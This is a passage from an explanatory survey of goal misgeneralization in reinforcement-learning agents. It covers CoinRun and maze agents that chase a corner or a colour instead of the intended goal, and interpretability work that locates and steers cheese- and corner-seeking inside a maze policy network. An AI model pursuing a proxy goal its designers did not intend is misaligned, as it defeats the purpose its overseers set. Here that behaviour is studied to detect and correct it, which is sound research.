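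So the actor had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to value the place beside the wall. They learned from the same gameplay and share the layers that process the image, differing only in the layers on top. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases. The disagreement did not affect the agent's choices, which the actor makes alone, but it could matter if training continued in new levels, where the critic's estimates would influence the updates.

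### Mazes with a corner, a gem or too many keys

The shortcut in CoinRun is a direction, but Langosco and colleagues got a similar result with a location. They trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a larger region around the corner, such as 5 by 5 squares, favour the corner less strongly.

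Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same failure in their own version, with the top left corner, and scored the agents in a way that other testers could copy. They measured skill by how much reward the agents earned in ordinary mazes. In the distinguishing mazes, they also calculated how much the agents would have earned if the reward had been for reaching the corner. The agents scored well on both, so poor navigation doesn't explain why they failed to reach the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the corner reward only to score the test, not to train the agents.

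Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line that moved around, so position couldn't be the shortcut. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, and allowing only for sampling error, the true rate is between about 82% and 94%. In the version that jbkjr and Langosco describe in the earlier post, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem, so it followed colour rather than shape with different shapes as well.

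Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted, since neither object is the one from training. If the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things, it did as intended. The test measures which of two features has more influence on the agent, but someone still has to decide which one is the shortcut.

Keys and Chests is different because the agent needs the shortcut, collecting keys, to do the intended task, opening chests. A chest opens when the agent touches it while holding a key, which uses up the key, and only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless.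 Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays at the top right of the screen.

The agent still opened chests, so both objects influenced it. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested instead that it collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. An agent following that rule would still earn the full reward, but later. Watching what the agent does after it picks up the last key would distinguish the two descriptions.

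Abdel Sadek and colleagues express the shortcut in their version as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. This reward blends two goals, and η is the weight on the intended one. They also note that good play is hard to distinguish from the shortcut, because a short detour for several keys can be the fastest way to open several chests. However, a detour for another key is clearly wasteful if the agent already holds a key for every remaining chest, so counting such detours would avoid most of the ambiguity.

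The clearest intermediate case comes from Monster Gridworld, a game in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but if the agent is carrying one when a monster attacks, both the monster and the shield disappear. The agent should therefore collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent was trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields would also have done well.

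The test episodes lasted 200 steps, and trained agents often destroyed all the monsters long before the end. Averaged over 100 episodes, the agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still shifted somewhat towards apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended goal and the shortcut. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes picked up shields at roughly the rate of a random agent, which picked them up only by accident, whereas the agent trained on 25-step episodes continued to seek them out. This is better evidence of a mixture than the CoinRun result because the comparison includes agents that learned the intended goal. The averages don't show whether the agent weighed shields against apples at every step or pursued them at different times.

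### Colour, shape and the random seed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a fault in the gem experiment. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a 64 by 64 image. In a sample of 100 levels, this reduction erased line objects about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. In many trials, the agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the red line. They consider the original result relatively weak for this reason.

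A rough calculation suggests that some preference for colour remains after the correction. It assumes that the two objects vanish independently, and that an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. The agent would see only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. It would then reach the gem 65% of the time, well below the actual 89%. An agent that always preferred the gem would reach it 85% of the time, which is within sampling error of 89%.

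Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze that was always 5 by 5 squares, had no dead ends, and contained objects in pure colours that stayed visible. Touching either object ended the attempt, so every completed attempt was a clear choice between them. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of graphics-processor time, compared with 40 hours in the original maze, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes. In the main experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes.

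Skill was measured by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one about 96. In a baseline test with an invisible object, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the object first about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time was treated as a full preference for it.

The first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and so did most of the next 100. Several were just as skilled but showed no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. These agents had the same reward, network design and kind of training mazes and differed only in their random seed, so the seed affected which object they went to.

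Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace the difference to how the agent receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so the network can find a yellow line through either grid and earn the same reward. On a black background, an agent that relies on just one of these two grids can see a yellow gem and a line of that grid's colour, but not a line of the other colour. Which grid it comes to rely on is arbitrary. The textured backgrounds in the original game aren't spread evenly over the three colours, which may explain why the red and green lines gave different results there.

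They tested this explanation by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a green line and a red line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both grids. If the explanation is right, agents that favour the green line over the red line should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They generally did, and the choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the choice between the gem and the red line.

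That leaves 44%, so the choice of colour grid explains much of the apparent preference for colour, but not all of it. Some results also don't fit this explanation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that both shape and colour affected its choices, shape more strongly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one grid shows the line, and expected them to generalize by shape. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly, and the researchers don't know why.

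Because the seed alone can change the outcome, a test result applies to the agent tested, not to the training method in general. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and offered each agent 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. A team that trained ten agents this way would have had about a 2% chance of producing one like it.

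### What these tests can miss

A distinguishing test can only detect a shortcut that someone has thought of. In one control condition, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible. Some of the agents still reached an object in only 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. These agents had evidently learned some way of searching a maze that doesn't depend on seeing the goal, which no test offering a choice between colours and shapes would have found. Ramanauskas and Şimşek leave open what this search method is.

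Two shortcuts can also predict the same choice, as "go right" and "go to the wall" did until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In the corner maze, a mouse that heads for the upper right corner will often follow the same route as one that takes the upward or rightward path at every fork. Their routes differ in mazes where the way to the corner begins by going down or left, so a tester needs enough of those mazes to tell the two shortcuts apart. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might also explain the behaviour they observed, and claim only that a plausible shortcut exists.

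An average score can hide an agent's switching between the task and the shortcut, even if the tester has the right shortcut in mind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided this by making 122 versions of the maze that differed only in where the cheese was, then colouring each square by the return the agent earned when the cheese was there. Some agents did well with the cheese in some squares and badly with it in others. The share of squares where they did well grew as training included more mazes that distinguish the task from the shortcut. The maps come from one training run out of eight for each method, so those squares might differ in other runs.

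## The maze agent that seeks both the cheese and the corner

An agent that reaches the cheese in some mazes and ignores it in others may be following a rule that a tester can discover. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a rule in one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. They studied first its behaviour and then the internals of its network, which makes this the best-documented case of a reinforcement-learning agent that learned a mixture of the intended task and a shortcut.

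The agent appears as a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. At each step, the agent's network receives a 64 by 64 pixel image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It has no memory, so its output depends only on the current image.

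Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents with the same algorithm, number of levels and number of steps as their CoinRun agent. Reaching the cheese ended an attempt. For each agent, the cheese could appear in a different region during training, ranging from the single top right square to the top right 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent trained with the 5 by 5 region.

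The agent can't have learned only to go to the corner. In training, the cheese could be up to four squares from the corner in each direction, so an agent that just ran to the corner would often have missed it, and networks trained this way reach the cheese in nearly every attempt. But training didn't determine what the agent would do when the cheese was further away. An agent that first ran to the top right and only then headed for the cheese would have earned almost the same reward as one that headed for the cheese from the start.

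### Predicting the mouse's choice

The decision square is the square where the route to the cheese and the route to the top right corner separate. A maze has none if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues recorded the mouse's path in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those where the cheese was in the 5 by 5 region used in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The cheese therefore influenced the mouse's path even when it was well outside the training region.

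They then used logistic regression to predict from the maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They tried 11 features, mostly distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square. Many of these are correlated. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance. Correlated features make regression coefficients unreliable, and even their signs can be misleading, so the team kept only the three features whose signs stayed the same over 2,000 random splits of the data. These were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese and the straight-line distances to the cheese from the decision square and from the corner. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger.

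| Features used for the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All three except cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All three except steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| All three except straight line to the cheese | 81.7% |

The maze affects which way the mouse goes, as in a switch whose gate depends on the situation. If the mouse chose at random at every decision square, with the same odds in every maze, no feature of the maze could predict its choices better than always guessing "cheese". Always guessing "cheese" is wrong 28.6% of the time, while predictions based on the three distances are wrong 17.6% of the time. Each validation set contained about 1,050 mazes, which makes the standard error a little over one percentage point, so the improvement isn't due to chance.

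A blend with a constant weight can also produce different choices in different mazes, because the values it combines differ between mazes. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later reward, so cheese five steps away is worth more to such an agent than cheese thirty steps away. Peli and Alex, two members of the team who analysed the behaviour further in a separate post, considered whether the cheese and the corner might each have a fixed value that shrinks with the number of steps. If so, straight-line distance, which ignores walls, should make no difference once the number of steps is known.

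Two of the team's example mazes are hard to reconcile with that model. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to reach cheese on the far side of the maze from where it starts, while in the other it passes up cheese near its start that would take a detour of two squares. A discounting agent with fixed values should find the nearby cheese more attractive, especially as the corner is still far away.

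Peli and Alex are confident about two of the three distances, the length of the route to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner, but less confident about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to take the first step towards the cheese. Looking only at the first step matters because a long route gives a mouse with some randomness in its actions more chances to go astray. When they repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not reduce accuracy.

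Mini and colleagues found similar results in other agents when they ran the same regression on the 13 whose cheese region was 3 by 3 or larger, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13, cheese-seeking was less likely when the cheese was more steps away or farther from the corner. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

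So the case against a constant blend rests mostly on the effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner, and Peli and Alex describe a blend that might account for it. In this blend, the mouse gets some value on every turn for being close to the corner and a fixed bonus for sharing a square with the cheese, but it has not learned that the cheese ends the attempt. It would then lose little value by visiting cheese near the corner, whereas visiting cheese far away would mean spending many turns in lower-value squares. Peli and Alex doubt that this model would predict the data well, but they did not fit it.

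Predictions from the three distances are still wrong in 17.6% of mazes. Adding the three other features that were predictive on their own raises the accuracy only to 84.1%. Some of the remaining error must come from randomness in the policy itself. In a set of 100 mazes, the median probability of the action towards the cheese at the decision square was 0.81. Even someone who knew that probability exactly would guess wrong in such a maze about one time in five. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a feature can have a large effect, such as raising the chance of reaching the cheese from 60% to 90%, without changing the best guess from "cheese".

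The median of 0.81 also counts against a switch in which the maze determines which goal the agent pursues, because that would give only probabilities near 0 or 1. Peli and Alex found that the chance of reaching the cheese changes fairly smoothly with distance. These results fit a blend whose weight depends on the maze, with the cheese counting for more when it is nearby or close to the corner.

### Channels that track the cheese

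Mini and colleagues looked for evidence inside the network, in a layer about halfway through. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and when someone moves the cheese, the positive patch moves with it. The researchers inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked out 11 in which a positive patch follows the cheese.

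A channel's values can depend on where the cheese is without affecting what the mouse does. To test whether the 11 channels affect the mouse, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced those channels' values with the ones it had computed for another maze, a method called resampling. If the channels affect the mouse only by encoding the cheese's position, resampling should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the places differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze.

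Across 200 mazes, resampling the cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Even if the channels tracked the cheese perfectly, the action wouldn't change every time, since the new position may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the mouse may have been going to the corner anyway. The 11% is harder to explain, because it should be close to zero if the channels convey only the position of the cheese.

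A second measurement gives weaker support. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over all free squares, and repeated this with 11 other channels chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

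The position of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect that they picked channels with a large influence in general. They also note that many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few large ones at important squares. Most squares in a maze are not decision squares, so the 40% and 11% figures are probably a better guide to the choice between cheese and corner.

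Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, roughly nine times the value that cheese normally produces there, without removing any information about the real cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation.

To measure how well this works, they took the cheese out of the maze, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated how probable the direct route to that square had become. For a route of t steps, the score is

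(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where p₁ is the probability of the correct action at the first step, and so on. Taking the t-th root stops long routes from scoring lower just because they are long. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all 11 channels. If every step had the same probability, these scores would give the mouse a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking ten steps to the target without a single wrong move or pause. It can still arrive after a few mistakes, so the scores understate how often it gets there.

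Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has cheese-tracking mechanisms besides the 11 channels. The edits are also much cruder than the pattern real cheese produces, which could explain some of the difference.

Both kinds of edit work less well the further the target is from the route between the starting square and the top right corner. When the target was far from this route, the mouse often went to the corner instead, and in some mazes its most probable path didn't change. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less reliably when it is far from the corner. The edits therefore seem to add something like cheese to the network's representation of the maze, where it competes with the attraction of the corner as real cheese does.

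So the channels may not be part of a goal at all. A reader of the team's first account of the work asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. The team replied that changing where the cheese appears to be is one way to redirect a cheese-seeking mechanism, and that different channels seem to feed computations that move the mouse toward the cheese under slightly different conditions. In the first half of this reply, the team concedes much of the objection. The experiments show that the cheese's position, as these channels represent it, influences the mouse, but they don't locate the part of the network that determines how much weight the cheese gets relative to the corner.

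### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations in this layer at once. Write A(maze, cheese, mouse) for the activations that the network computes for a given maze, cheese position and mouse position. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes when the mouse is at the start:

v_cheese = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

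The researchers calculated this once for each maze, then added a multiple of it at every step, wherever the mouse was:

A′ = A + α × v_cheese

With α = −1, they subtract the vector. At the starting square, this recreates the activations for a maze without cheese. The activations also depend on the mouse's position, so the subtraction does not recreate them at other squares and was not guaranteed to have a sensible effect there.

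In 100 mazes, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly headed for the top right. Random vectors of a similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect isn't just from disturbing the network.

The vector seems to hide the cheese at one location rather than weaken cheese-seeking in general. In many mazes, with a few exceptions, a mouse with the vector subtracted behaves exactly as it would if the cheese weren't there. A vector from one maze also works in a maze with different walls, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. If the vector weakened cheese-seeking in general, it should work wherever the cheese is.

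Adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, has almost no effect on how often the mouse chooses the cheese. This makes some sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular place, because the network has already detected the cheese and more evidence of it changes nothing. This explanation may not hold for every agent, since adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze for the agent with a 6 by 6 cheese region.

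The top-right vector comes from a different comparison. Turner, the supervisor of the project, describes how a colleague had noticed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when there is an open path to the extreme corner. In some mazes there isn't one, since walls fill the last few squares. Turner therefore opened such a path and took the difference between the activations with and without it:

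v_corner = A(maze with the path opened, cheese, start) − A(original maze, cheese, start)

(The formula in the main text of the paper has the two mazes the other way round and leaves out the cheese in one of them. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both describe the version given here.)

Adding this vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the top right corner. In one maze, the mouse normally ends up in a dead end some way below the corner, but with the vector added it reaches the corner. Half the vector has a minor effect in that maze, and the full vector has a strong one. Five times the vector adds little more, and at twenty times the mouse moves down and left almost regardless of where it is. Subtracting the vector has almost no effect, and Turner says he doesn't know why.

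| Intervention | Effect on the mouse |
| --- | --- |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | Goes to the corner more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Almost none |

A possible explanation is that the top-right vector also changes what the network registers about the maze. Adding it might act like opening a path to the extreme corner. Subtracting it should then change nothing, because the original maze has no such path to remove. A commenter on Turner's post suggested a similar reading, in which the mouse always values going up and right and the vector makes it act as if it could go further in that direction. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector should then lower the priority,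 so the asymmetry is slight evidence against their account.

One of Turner's tests also suggests that the vector may represent a particular place, and not just an instruction to go to the corner. Vectors often transfer from one maze to another, but when he added one from a small maze in a larger maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the larger maze. The game draws small mazes in the centre of the image with walls around them, so the top right of a small maze can be near the middle of a large one.

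Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time makes the mouse both ignore the cheese and go to the extreme top right. Turner had not expected this, because the layers that follow are highly nonlinear and the network never encountered such changes in training. The result suggests that information about the cheese and information about the corner are at least partly separate at this layer. The test is limited, though, because both interventions favour the corner at a decision square, so they don't conflict there. A harder test would strengthen the pull of both the cheese and the corner, but that isn't possible with these two vectors because adding the cheese vector has no effect.

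The cheese vector also worked clearly in nearly all of the 14 other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Before testing them, Turner recorded an 80% probability that it would work in at least seven. The exceptions were the agent with the single-square region, which never goes out of its way for the cheese, and the agent with the 2 by 2 region, which does so too rarely for a clear result.

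### A channel that signals "up"

The layer with the cheese-tracking channels is only halfway through the network, and much of the processing that determines the action comes after it. Another researcher later studied the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the final layers that produce the action probabilities. The researcher compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up for the cheese in one and right in the other, and looked for channels that respond very differently to the two.

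The activations of one of them, channel 121, summed to about 36 when the way to the cheese led up and between 1 and 11 when it led elsewhere. In random mazes with the cheese in the 5 by 5 training region, a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese outside that region, the signal was much less reliable. The mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes when it stood on a decision square and the sum was above 30, but this usually took it to the corner rather than the cheese.

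Channel 73 does the same for "right". In mazes like those in training, when this channel was high at a decision square, the cheese was to the right and the mouse went right in 98% of cases. In the other mazes, the mouse also went right 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% of cases and the corner in 65%. The final layers respond to a strong signal in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the signal matches the position of the cheese less often in mazes unlike those in training.

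To test whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the researcher set all its activations to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The original agent found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the edited agent in 52%. Only the edited agent succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original did in 3.5%. The difference of 12 percentage points is about nine standard errors, so the channel clearly influences what the mouse does.

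The experiment doesn't show that zeroing the channel repairs the agent's goal. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom has to go up to reach cheese at the bottom right, and weakening any tendency to go up should help it. The researcher chose these mazes for that reason and claims only that the signal is usually harmful there. If the cheese were at the top left, the same edit might well make the agent worse at reaching it. The mazes also had to be fairly small, because the original agent hardly ever finds cheese in the bottom right corner of a 25 by 25 maze.

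The researcher also cautions that in mazes like those in training, decision squares are on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, which exaggerates the contrast between the two sets of mazes. Several other channels in this layer seem to signal directions, but the researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes. In one maze, setting 16 influential channels to zero changed the policy a lot, yet the mouse still went to the cheese, so the relevant information must be spread over many channels. Some of these channels are never close to zero in normal play, so zero is also an odd value to set them to.

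The program that generates the mazes always puts walls on certain squares of the grid and corridors on others, so from many squares the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally. Channels with a simple meaning such as "up" might not exist in a network trained on less regular mazes.

Together with the earlier results, this study narrows down where the mixture arises. Halfway through the network, some channels follow the cheese even when it is far from the corner, but in the last convolutional layer the direction signals often point to the corner instead. The mouse therefore goes to the corner even though the network has detected the cheese, because something in the layers between gives the cheese's position too little influence on the direction signals. The further the cheese is from the corner, the less often channel 121 points to the cheese, which matches the regression results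 for the mouse's behaviour.

### Several goals, one goal or an old habit

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that how strongly it pursues each depends on the context. They draw on shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a set of simple parts that influence its decisions. In this theory, each part becomes more active in situations like those in which training rewarded it. During training, moves that served only to reach the cheese nearly always happened when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner. On this view, cheese-seeking should be stronger the closer the cheese is to the mouse and to the corner, and it should be possible to weaken cheese-seeking without weakening corner-seeking.

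Much of the evidence fits shard theory. With the cheese vector subtracted, the mouse runs competently to the top right instead of wandering, and the two vectors have separate effects. The evidence is weaker for the theory's most distinctive prediction, that straight-line distance to the cheese matters in addition to the number of steps. The team had proposed testing this before the project began. Straight-line distance wouldn't matter to a standard discounting agent, so a clear effect would have been strong support, but it made no difference in the second batch of 10,000 runs.

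The mouse sometimes ends up neither at the cheese nor in the top right corner. The team at first treated these cases as exceptions, then concluded that the agent must have more than two goals. That may be correct, but if we can add a goal for every surprising destination, we can fit any behaviour. Peli and Alex suggest a better test: whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze. An agent with one fixed set of values should not abandon the cheese halfway along the route without a new reason. Statistics from decision squares can't show this, because they include only one choice per maze.

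The channel 121 study suggests that the agent may instead have a single goal, the cheese, but follow direction signals that are reliable only in mazes like those in training. If so, the final layers should respond to a strong signal in the same way everywhere, and they do. Correcting the signals should also be enough to make the agent go to the cheese, but zeroing channel 121 is at most a first step towards testing that.

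The mouse very rarely gets stuck in unexpected places, and its errors mostly lead to the top right. If the signals were merely unreliable, it should also take wrong turns into dead ends. Opening a path to the extreme corner also attracts the mouse, although the cheese hasn't moved, and an agent that sought only the cheese would have no reason to respond to that. The signals must therefore contain something specific about the corner. If so, the disagreement with Mini and colleagues is partly about wording, because a set of signals that steers the mouse competently to the corner is hard to distinguish from a corner goal.

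The researcher who studied channel 121 also offers what they call a wild guess about how the mixture arose. The mouse may first have learned to go to the top right corner, since that already earns some reward, and then gradually learned to go to the cheese. Once it reached the cheese in every training maze, there was nothing left to correct, and training ended before its tendency to go to the corner had disappeared. This guess is about how the network developed, so it is compatible with either of the other readings of its present structure.

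If the pull toward the corner is a leftover habit, copies of the network saved early in training should go to the corner almost regardless of the cheese, and later copies should respond to cheese at increasing distances. The strength of the corner's influence should also depend on when training stopped. None of the results described here test these predictions, since they all come from finished networks. The agent with the 15 by 15 region still goes to the corner occasionally, which fits the idea of a leftover habit, but it would also do so if it had a corner goal that training never penalized enough to remove.

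It is also unclear how far these findings apply to more capable agents. In the comments on Peli and Alex's post, one reader argued that the network is too weak, or its training too simple, to support general conclusions. The reader offered an even bet that an agent trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. The team replied that the network has more than enough capacity, because a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learns to reach the cheese every time. They added that networks they had retrained behaved similarly. They expected a DreamerV3 agent to also learn some mixture of the two goals, and said they would be somewhat surprised by a rate above 90%. Neither side reported running the experiment.

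## Which parts of the input the agent relies on

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese and edited activations to learn what the maze agent responded to. Attribution methods instead use the network's calculations to divide one output, such as an action's score or the critic's estimate, among the parts of the input that contributed to it.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient ∂f/∂x, the rate at which an output f changes when a pixel x changes slightly and everything else stays the same. An importance map colours each part of the image by such a score, so that the most influential parts stand out.

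A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss an influence that has reached its limit. Suppose an activation a is 3 and the output is a or 1, whichever is smaller. Lowering a slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without the activation. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over a path from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual activations:

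attribution to aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αa) dα

Here F calculates the output from the activations a, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the actual activations). In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3 and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The attributions always add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline.

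### What a CoinRun critic responds to

One research team used this method on a CoinRun agent that it had trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The agent failed only about one level in 200. Only the coin earns reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will get it. The team attributed this estimate to the activations in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where channels that respond to particular objects were easiest to find.

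The team reduced the layer's 32 channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by combining a small number of patterns. They calculated attributions for a few thousand frames of play, separated the positive and negative parts, and extracted the patterns. Each pattern consisted almost entirely of one channel. To label the patterns, the team looked at the pieces of the game image that activated them most strongly. The main patterns responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

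Coins usually raised the critic's estimate, and buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The features also explained some odd changes in the estimate. At one point, it rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

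This seems to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no significant difference to their critic, but the two teams trained different agents on slightly different versions of the game. It is also possible that a critic that responds to the coin treats it only as a sign that the end of the level is near.

The team checked its labels by changing the next layer's weights so that one feature no longer affected that layer. It then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

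| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly affected the obstacle it targeted. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the labels predicted which failures would become more common. They also show that the actor uses these features, although the team found them through the critic.

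The feature labeled as a buzzsaw detector does detect buzzsaws, but the network must have other ways of detecting them. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature raised the failure rate by only about 39% as much. So if removing one feature for a shortcut has a small effect, a tester can't conclude that the shortcut has little influence.

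Some attributions also had the wrong sign. For example, a buzzsaw sometimes made a positive contribution. The team's best guess is that this happens when objects appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training can't distinguish these solutions, just as it couldn't determine w when the task and the shortcut had equal preferences.

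Attribution was much harder to interpret when the team trained agents on only 100 levels. These agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. The critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. On average, two researchers judged 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Still, a lack of variety in training can encourage a shortcut and make it harder to recognise in the network.

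### The Pong agents that watched their opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The intended way to play is to watch the ball, but the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights over 100,000 frames played by a random agent. An agent can therefore put its paddle in nearly the right place by copying its opponent.

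The importance maps of ordinary image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that watches the ball, moves its own paddle and aims past its opponent. But an agent that uses the opponent to locate the ball could produce the same map. The map correctly shows that the opponent influences the network, but the viewer has to guess what the network uses it for.

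Researchers found the shortcut in an agent with a different design, a concept bottleneck, which must base its decisions on quantities that people can name. The agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position and colour, which in these experiments came from the game's memory, not from the image. Fixed formulas then calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, and a small neural network chooses an action from these quantities. After training the agent, the researchers converted this network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action.

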